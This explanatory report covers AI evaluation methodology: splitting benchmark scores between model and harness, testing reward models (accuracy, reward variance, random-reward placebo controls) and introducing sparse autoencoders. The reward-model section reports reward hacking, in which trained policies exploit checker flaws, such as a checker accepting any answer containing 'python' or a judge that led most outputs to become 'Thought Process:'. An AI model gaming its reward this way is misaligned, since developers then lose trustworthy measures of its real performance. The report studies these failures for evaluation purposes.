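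With effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. For this model on these games, the harness affected the score more than the effort level did. Astra could gain at most 3.3 more points in the adapter, so these results can't show whether reasoning adds much once a model has a good memory.

If Astra did no hidden reasoning at the setting in that row, the adapter had little to retain, and most of the 61.5-point gain would have to come from a fuller record of the game. A run with compaction alone could test this, but ARC Prize, like OpenAI, reported the two features only together.

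News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects TNW's earlier coverage, points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point gap, and moving Astra to the adapter accounts for the other 37.2. Changing the harness before the model could give a different split, because Sol might have gained more or less than Astra from the adapter.

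| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Astra 62.7%, Sol 7.8%, both in the Standard harness | Astra does much better than Sol when each has only its own notes | Astra leads by the same margin with other software |
| Astra 99.9% in the Provider Adapter | Astra with OpenAI's memory features can solve nearly all these games efficiently | The new model alone accounts for the rise from 7.8% |
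| Astra 96.7% in the adapter with effort set to none | The harness mattered more than the effort level here | Reasoning is unnecessary |
| Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games | OpenAI's bundle of changes helped Sol | Either setting alone would have tripled the score |

### A common harness or the developer's own

ARC Prize defends its Standard harness mainly as a fair basis for comparing models from different companies. It also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only this harness, and it is concerned that a harness can contain the solution. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game in a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score mostly reflects what the builders knew about the game.

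OpenAI replies that a test should use the settings people use. It trains and deploys its models to reason privately and have that reasoning available later. A harness that discards the reasoning measures the model in a condition that its users rarely meet. Human players can also remember their reasoning from earlier moves.

The Duke result is a good argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a poor one against retained reasoning and compaction. Those features contain no knowledge of ARC-AGI-3, and any developer who pays for OpenAI's models can switch them on. The remaining argument, about comparability, also has a weakness, because the same harness can handicap one model more than another. If the harness deletes private reasoning, a model that keeps its plans there loses much more than one that puts them in its visible notes.

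This may have affected a ranking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% to Sol's 7.8% in the official test on the Semi-Private set, and that ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning. According to The Decoder's account of the later dispute, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had reached Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's had. If so, the harness was less neutral than it seemed. On the public games, OpenAI's changes raised Sol's score by 25 points, slightly more than Opus 5's lead on the Semi-Private set. This makes the size of the lead uncertain, but it doesn't show that Sol was the equal of Opus 5, because the game sets differ and Opus 5 might also have gained from better memory handling.

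ARC Prize now publishes and labels results from both harnesses, so readers can choose the score that fits their claim. A buyer who wants to know what a product can do needs the score with the developer's memory features. Someone comparing how well two models use the same limited information needs the score from the common harness, along with some assurance that it treats both models alike.

### Dividing a score between model and harness

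When evaluators run every model in every harness, they can write each score as a sum:

score = mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run error

The mean is the average of all the scores. The model effect is the model's average across harnesses minus that mean, and the harness effect is the harness's average across models minus the mean. The interaction is the average score of a model-harness pairing minus the sum of these three terms. The run-to-run error is a single run's score minus the average for its pairing.

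*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for ten models run in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. The mean score was 65.0. The model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8, so its effect is −12.2, and the harness Goose averaged 62.5, so its effect is −2.5. Adding both effects to the mean gives a predicted score of 50.3 for Qwen in Goose, but the actual score was 25.9. The remaining −24.4 is interaction between the model and the harness plus run-to-run error. Yao and colleagues ran each pairing once, so their data can't separate the two, though a shortfall of that size on 274 tasks is very unlikely to be chance.

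Squaring the terms of each kind and summing the squares over all the scores gives that kind's share of the variance. People usually compare these shares to decide whether the model or the harness matters more.

### Studies that seem to disagree

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more when the tasks are long and the models are of similar strength. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software engineering problems in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark in a standardised harness called SEAL, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference for a single model is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in SEAL. They took these figures from a public leaderboard, so the two tests may have differed in other ways.

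They also ran an experiment on 100 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with three models and three harnesses. The simplest harness had no summaries, retries or checks, and the most elaborate could detect its own errors and return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Calculated from their table of average scores, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance and the model for 3%. The other 9% comes from the interaction between the two and any run-to-run error left in the averages.

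In three larger studies, by contrast, scores varied more with the model than with the harness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses. In *MedicalHarness*, which covers five models, five harnesses and 107 tasks with three runs of each, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and run-to-run error for 18%. From the scores in *Harness-Bench*, the corresponding shares are 51% for the model, 11% for the harness and 38% for interaction and error combined.

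Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of models. Suppose a plain harness adds nothing to a model's score and another harness always adds 5 points. In the plain harness, the models score 40 and 60 in the first comparison below, and 58 and 60 in the second.

| | Models far apart | Models close together |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the plain harness | 40 and 60 | 58 and 60 |
| Scores in the better harness | 45 and 65 | 63 and 65 |
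| Model effects | −10 and +10 | −1 and +1 |
| Harness effects | −2.5 and +2.5 | −2.5 and +2.5 |
| Model's share of the variance | 100/106.25 = 94% | 1/7.25 = 14% |
| Harness's share of the variance | 6.25/106.25 = 6% | 6.25/7.25 = 86% |

The better harness adds exactly 5 points in both comparisons, but it accounts for 6% of the variance in the first and 86% in the second. A share of variance describes only the particular set of models and harnesses compared, not models and harnesses in general.

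Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, while Shi and colleagues deliberately covered a wide range, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Each study's result is roughly what one would expect from the models it chose.

Even within a single study, the relative effects of the model and the harness depend on which models are included. Leaving the two weakest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, out of the *Harness-Bench* table lowers the model's share of the variance from 51% to 31% and raises the harness's share from 11% to 28%. The ranking of the harnesses also changes, with Goose moving from the second-lowest average across all ten models to the second-highest across the remaining eight. In *MedicalHarness*, on questions about long patient histories, the variance between harnesses was 0.64 times the variance between models when all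 five models were included, and 1.45 times when only three were.

The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, while Yao and colleagues compared seven finished products whose makers had all solved the basic problems. Five of the seven had average scores within two points of one another.

The headline ratios also compare different quantities. Shi and colleagues' 5.2 is a ratio of ranges, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model. Variance grows with the square of a difference. In the example with models far apart, the range across models is 4 times the range across harnesses, so the variance is 16 times as large. Converted to variances, the 5.2 would be much larger.

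Each study has weaknesses. A single run on 100 tasks with a success rate near 58% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the small differences between Zhang, Xu and colleagues' models, and the six rank changes they count, could be partly due to chance. Shi and colleagues ran each model in only two harnesses, a shared one and the one from the model's developer. They never ran a Claude model in Codex or a GPT model in Claude Code, so they could compare those two harnesses only by assuming that model and harness effects are additive.

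Interactions between model and harness are harder to explain away. No harness was best for all ten models in *Harness-Bench*, and on its 26 tasks with images and other media, Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. Small differences between harnesses are less reliable. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested those choices on others. The average score was within 0.14 points of the score with a single shared harness, although the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. In *MedicalHarness*, the best harness for a model was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of 20 comparisons.

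The problem may fade as models improve, because a capable model could manage its own notes and recover from its own errors. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76 across the ten models). Zhang, Xu and colleagues doubt that better models will be enough, since a model cannot use information that its harness has deleted. Astra's results support their doubt, because it scored far higher than Sol in the Standard harness and still gained 37 points from a better memory.

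### The comparison that a claim about a model needs

Suppose a company's old model in its old harness completes 50% of a set of tasks, and its new model in a new harness completes 62%. The company credits the new model. Two more runs can test this, one for each pairing that the company left out:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 57% |
| New model | 54% | 62% |

The new model adds 4 points in the old harness and 5 in the new one, while the new harness adds 7 points with the old model and 8 with the new one. The new model is better, but it accounts for less than half of the 12-point gain. If the new model had scored 50% in the old harness, the company could claim only that the model is better in the new harness.

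Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend this two-by-two grid as the smallest design that can separate the effects. They also accept testing both models in one harness and publishing its details, which takes fewer runs and supports a claim about the models in that harness. As in an ablation, every pairing of model and harness needs the same tasks and resources, and several runs.

When the models come from different companies, it makes sense to test every model in one common harness and in each company's own. If the same model wins in all of them, the claim that it is the better model is well supported. If the winner changes, the claim has to specify the harness. Testing each model only in its own company's harness compares two products. A buyer may want that comparison, but neither company can attribute the result to its model.

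Even a clear win in the same harness doesn't show why the model won. Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so practice on similar puzzles could have helped it. Its gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder. The official ARC-AGI-3 test supports the claim that Opus 5 plays that benchmark's games better than earlier Claude models. The claim that it reasons better in general would require similar gains on kinds of games that nobody could have trained it on.

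## Testing a reward model

The comparisons in the previous section treat each model as finished. Developers also often credit a better score to a part used in training, the reward model. They usually make three claims together: the reward model ranks answers correctly, using it improves the policy, and the improvement comes from the information in its rewards.

### Accuracy by domain

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, after a person or a program has marked the better answer in each pair. Under the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores, or rewards, determines the probability that the first answer is better:

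P(answer 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and equal rewards give 50%.

The usual measure of a reward model on its own task is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward. Only the order of the two rewards matters, so a correctly ordered pair with rewards of 2 and 1 counts the same as one with rewards of 1.01 and 1.

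*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones. A reward model gets credit only if it gives the good answer the highest reward. Guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. A reward model that gets 90% of the pairs right puts the good answer first in 70% to 90% of the sets of four, depending on whether its errors are spread out or fall in the same sets. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so they are less likely to be in a reward model's training data.

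The overall score is the unweighted mean of six domain scores. The table gives the results for a specialised reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that the researchers prompted to judge answers.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | 78.5 | 67.4 |
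| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 37.2 | 57.5 |
| Mathematics | 183 | A correct solution | 70.0 | 85.2 |
| Safety | 450 | The right choice between helping and refusing | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| Focus | 495 | An answer that keeps to the question | 95.4 | 84.1 |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally correct answers | 83.2 | 80.9 |
| Unweighted mean | | | 76.7 | 77.7 |

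Ties has its own scoring rule and is the only domain in which the size of score differences counts. A policy asked to name a colour of the rainbow could give any of seven correct answers. The reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

QRM's mean of 76.7 doesn't show its serious weakness on precise instructions, where it picks the right answer only 37.2% of the time, not far above guessing. A developer who used it to teach a policy to follow formatting rules would often reward the wrong answers. Gemini has almost the same mean but scores 20 points higher on precise instructions. With 160 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 5.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

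The ranking of the two also depends on the weights. If every prompt counted equally, instead of every domain, QRM would score 83.0 and Gemini 79.1.

The benchmark's labels may also contain some errors. For factuality, two language models judged each answer, and the researchers kept an answer only if the two agreed. They only spot-checked these labels, whereas they verified every label in mathematics.

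### Choosing answers and training on them

A developer can use a reward model without changing the policy. In *best-of-N selection*, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm instead uses the scores to make high-scoring answers more likely, then the policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

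Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts success in each use. For best-of-N, they used one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the answer it rated highest for each prompt. Across the reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score of the selected answers on the tests. Benchmark accuracy therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the answers' average scores (0.87 squared is 0.76).

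Domain scores were informative too. Accuracy in the mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and coding tests especially well. The Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests directly measured those skills.

The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The result is a good reason to prefer a reward model that scores 75 to one that scores 50, but a weaker reason to prefer one that scores 77 to one that scores 76. The answers also all came from a single policy.

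The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy with PPO, the method described in the section on ablation, using each of 17 reward models separately. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. A comparison model trained directly on the same preference data, without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. Very inaccurate reward models produced worse policies than the others. But all those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the comparison model's level, so a difference of almost 19 points in accuracy had little effect.

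Some of the most accurate reward models did much worse, often failing to improve the policy, and changing the strength of the penalty did not help. These reward models were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tulu model, from a different line. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used to train the policy. Other reward-model benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well but reinforcement learning results poorly.

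Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. For each policy, they report the best version saved at any point in training, which would hide cases where a policy improved and then collapsed.

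### Why learning speed depends on more than order

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of the policy's own answers. If those rewards are nearly equal, they provide little signal for learning, even when the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

They measure this with *reward variance*, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward on that prompt. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because it weights each answer by how often the policy writes it.

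Suppose a policy writes good, fair and poor answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models, A and B, score the four kinds of answer on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Poor | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0 | 0 | 0 |

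Both reward models rank every pair correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%. The reward variance is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²)/3 = 0.107 for A and (0.01² + 0² + 0.01²)/3 = 0.00007 for B, so B's variance is about 1,600 times smaller.

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has an adjustable number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. One training step changes the logit by

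step size × probability of the answer × (its reward − the mean reward)

With a step size of 1, the good answer's logit rises by 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.133 under A and by 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.0033 under B. After one step, the policy writes the good answer 37.9% of the time under A and 33.4% under B. The policy needs about 40 steps under B to get as far as it does in one step under A.

In best-of-N selection, A and B are equally useful. If the policy writes four answers, the probability that at least one is good is 1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 80%, and in that case both reward models rank a good one first. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which fits the strong correlation Malik and colleagues found.

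B can work better than A for training a weaker policy. If half the policy's answers are gibberish and the other three kinds make up a sixth each, the variance is 0.143 for A and 0.245 for B. The policy would then sooner learn to stop writing gibberish if trained with B, although B would still be poor for teaching it the difference between fair and good answers.

Razin and colleagues prove three general results:

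- The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer.
- A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow at improving the policy's true quality. An almost completely inaccurate one can be fast, for instance if it happens to give one excellent answer a far higher reward than all the others.
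- For some pairs of reward models, which one teaches faster depends on the starting policy.

All three proofs assume that the algorithm uses the exact direction of improvement, which real training has to estimate from samples. The proofs of the second and third results also assume a simple policy like the one in the example. The first result sets only a minimum learning time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

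Razin and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They measured "true" quality with another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for human judgment. They made one of the reward models by squeezing ArmoRM's rewards closer together without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. An ordinary reward model with a variance of 0.630 ranked just 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, yet training with it improved true quality much faster.

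After one pass through the training data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy's correlation was negative partly because the experiment included the squeezed reward model, and Razin and colleagues do not suggest that accuracy is harmful in general. In longer training, inaccurate reward models stopped improving true quality sooner, and true quality sometimes fell as the policy learned to exploit their mistakes (*reward hacking*).

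High variance was not enough either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true quality.

How much variance matters may depend on the training algorithm. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example above, this division would erase the difference between A and B. Razin and colleagues mainly used an algorithm without this division, but they report that their conclusions also hold with GRPO. With real reward models, dividing by a very small spread also magnifies any errors in the rewards.

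Low variance could explain why reward models from another line trained the Tulu policy badly. They may also have misjudged the policy's unfamiliar style of answer. An evaluator could test both explanations by having experts rank a few hundred of the policy's own answers, then measuring each reward model's variance and accuracy on them.

### Similar benchmark scores, different policies

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied *generative reward models*, which write a justification before they name the better answer. They compared two, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On three benchmarks, the pairwise accuracies were almost identical:

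| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, as pairs | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy, RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with a poor justification, Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Correct choices with a poor justification, RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

The RewardBench 2 scores are higher than those in the official ranking because Lai and colleagues split each set of four answers into three pairs and left out the Ties subset.

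They then used each reward model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on eight tests increased from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. The developer could not have detected this problem from the benchmark accuracies or the rising reward.

Even the successful policy improved only on the three tests of general conversation, where it gained between 10.9 and 24.5 points. It lost between 0.3 and 3.5 points on each of the other five tests, which covered mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. The claim that this reward model improves the policy therefore holds only for general conversation.

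Lai and colleagues think the justifications explain the collapse. In their example, a user describes a disastrous presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply but justifies the choice by citing that reply's bullet points. A policy trained with that reward model could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. The researchers call a correct choice with a poor justification *spurious correctness*, and the last two rows of the table show how often it occurred.

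They combine the two measures into a fidelity score, the share of all pairs for which the model makes the correct choice and gives a sound justification. On HelpSteer3 this is 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6% for RRM-32B. Across the reward models they used in training, the correlation with the policy's final performance ranged across benchmarks from 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity and from 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

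These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, two of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give sound justifications. The models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 also ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which makes a strong correlation with accuracy unlikely. Smaller drops in fidelity did not always lead to a worse policy. Training Qwen3-14B further on correct choices alone lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with the new version scored 59.4, compared with 59.1 with the original.

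The measure of justifications has two weaknesses. The same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference justifications and judged whether the others matched them, although Lai and colleagues checked its judgments against those of people. A written justification may also differ from what determined the choice. The comparison is strong evidence that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar results in training, but weaker evidence that poor justifications caused the collapse.

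*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, also supports the idea that some errors do far more damage than others. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a policy can learn to exploit errors that have a consistent trigger. In one experiment the review describes, a checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. In another, a language model used as a judge tended to accept responses that merely began like a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

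Errors of this kind may hardly affect benchmark accuracy, because few benchmark answers contain the trigger. During training, however, the policy keeps writing whatever earns a reward, so the trigger can become common. The evaluator should therefore measure the reward model's accuracy again on answers the policy writes late in training, and should track the policy's true performance with a test that doesn't use the reward model.

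### Random rewards as a placebo

If the policy improves, the evaluator can run a placebo control to find out whether the information in the rewards caused the improvement. The control repeats the same training with rewards that contain no information.

The best-known experiments of this kind use mathematics problems. Instead of a reward model, a program compares the policy's final answer with the correct one. Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In the placebo version, each answer earns a reward at random.

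In theory, this should teach the policy nothing. If a checker's errors are random, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of right answers it rejects)

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has J = 0.7, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. A coin toss accepts half the wrong answers and rejects half the right ones, so J = 0.

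In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported a result that seemed to contradict this. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. But models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

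Researchers have proposed three main explanations: a side effect of the training algorithm, memorised test questions, and the strength of the starting model.

Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, which PPO also uses to limit each update. GRPO, the algorithm they used, typically keeps each token's new probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. With random rewards, updates on average leave the probability unchanged between these limits, raise it when it is below the lower limit, and reduce it when it is above the upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, this token can't pass its upper limit, so the downward push never occurs. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can pass either. Clipping may therefore strengthen habits the model already has, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in a style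 like computer code, which could help it reach correct answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper bound on this effect and concluded that it is too small to teach a model anything useful. They say that clipping makes the policy's answers more predictable, but that this alone does not make them more accurate.

**Memorised questions.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Neither model could complete any question from LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen2.5, so Qwen had almost certainly seen many MATH-500 questions before.

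Wu and colleagues tested whether memory explained the gains by generating random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each requiring five or ten steps. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards led to unstable training and no reliable improvement. Reversed rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined its performance. If Qwen's general mathematical ability had caused the earlier gains from random rewards, it should have produced similar gains on these problems.

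Memorisation and clipping can act together. If Qwen has memorised an answer, it already gives that answer's tokens a high probability, and clipping could raise that probability further.

However, the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways. They were long calculations with decimal answers, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers. The results show that random rewards do not help Qwen on every kind of mathematics, but other unseen problems might have given a different result.

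Wu and colleagues also found a simpler reason for part of the improvement. Qwen's untrained models score much lower when the question comes in the standard chat format, which they have not learned to use. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it back to the score it had without that format. The evaluator should therefore test the untrained model with the prompt that gives it the highest score.

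**A strong starting model.** Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, which neither memorised questions nor a peculiarity of Qwen2.5-Math would explain. They argue that a random reward does less harm to a model that is usually right. A coin toss rewards two wrong answers on average when 12 of the model's 16 answers are correct, and six when only 4 are correct. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who failed to get consistent gains from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

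### A test on models at different stages of training

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have published versions from many stages of its training. The tests used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

Late in the main phase of training, the model solved 2.5% of these problems. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. The developers then began a second phase with a more selective set of texts. Early in this phase, the model solved 13.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs with random rewards ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four gained much less or nothing.

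Memorised answers cannot explain gains on new problems. However, the second phase included more task-specific material, so the model may have become familiar with this *type* of problem.

Mao and colleagues also tested Chen's explanation. They recorded a set of answers with random rewards and trained both versions of the model on it. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. With answers written by the later version, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Both versions were trained on the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so that number cannot explain the difference. Some property of the later version must have made it more responsive to the training.

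A further experiment replaced the text of each question with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, training with random rewards raised the accuracy of one version from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that training with random rewards can lead a model to use abilities it already has if the prompt indicates the kind of task. Clipping alone probably does not explain why random rewards began to help mainly at later stages, because the same was true of training without rewards on worked solutions with the numbers masked.

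The most striking figures are the best of many runs, and the effect of random rewards was inconsistent. Across 12 versions from the second phase, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. This may be why other researchers found little benefit for OLMo2.

Mao and colleagues did not study Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, where there is strong evidence that the model memorised questions. Random rewards might bring out memorised answers in one model and an underused skill in another. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

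### What follows for correct rewards

It would be a mistake to conclude from the Qwen result that correct rewards are useless. The effect of the information is the difference between training with correct rewards and training with the placebo, and that difference varies enormously:

| Model and test | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 7.7 |
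| OLMo-2-7B, early in its main training, on new problems | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B, late in its main training, on new problems | 79.5 | 4.3 | 75.2 |

In the first row, crediting correct rewards with all 29.1 points would overstate their effect. In the second, neither kind of reward helped, probably because the model still lacked the knowledge to learn from them. In the third, almost all the gain required correct rewards. So a claim that the information in a reward caused an improvement needs a placebo run with the same starting model and the same test.

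The difference can also understate the value of the information. If a policy can reach 80% at most and the placebo takes it from 50% to 72%, even perfect rewards can add only another 8 points. But correct rewards might have produced the whole 30-point improvement without the process that made the placebo work. A harder test on which the placebo gains little gives a better estimate.

One placebo run is not enough. A researcher who had done only one of the eight runs in the OLMo experiment could have concluded that random rewards were worthless or that they added more than 60 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend several runs, more than one family of models and a benchmark newer than the models. They also recommend a second control that rewards correct formatting, because a policy may gain points just by learning the answer format the checker requires.

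Coin tosses are a poor placebo for a learned reward model because they also change the reward variance, which affects the speed of learning. Shuffling the reward model's own scores among the answers to each prompt avoids this at the start of training. The scores stay the same but no longer depend on which answer is better. If the policy improves much more with the original scores than with the shuffled ones, the information in the original scores mattered. That information could still be about length, which a comparison with the length-only placebo in the earlier list of claims would reveal.

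## Testing an interpretability technique

Experts can test a reward model on pairs of answers whose quality they can judge. An interpretability technique is harder to test because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses internally. Researchers therefore evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with indirect measures. They often cite good results on these measures in support of three different claims:

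- The *reconstruction claim* is that the SAE can rebuild the model's activations from a few features.
- The *feature claim* is that the SAE's features are the ones the model really has.
- The *usefulness claim* is that the SAE helps someone do a task, such as finding a model's hidden faults.

Reconstruction is the SAE's training goal, and an evaluator can measure it directly. The feature claim is about something nobody can observe in a real model. The usefulness claim is a contribution claim, so testing it requires comparing people or programs working with and without the SAE.

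### Encoder, dictionary and loss

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, the list has 2,304 numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction. An activation x is then a sum of a few of these directions, f₁, f₂ and so on, in different strengths:

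x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

An SAE tries to recover this sum. Its *encoder* converts x into a list of feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its *decoder* contains the *dictionary*, which has one direction d for each feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. In the original design, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

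The squared term penalises reconstruction errors, and the other term penalises using many or strong features. λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, BatchTopK applies that limit on average across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

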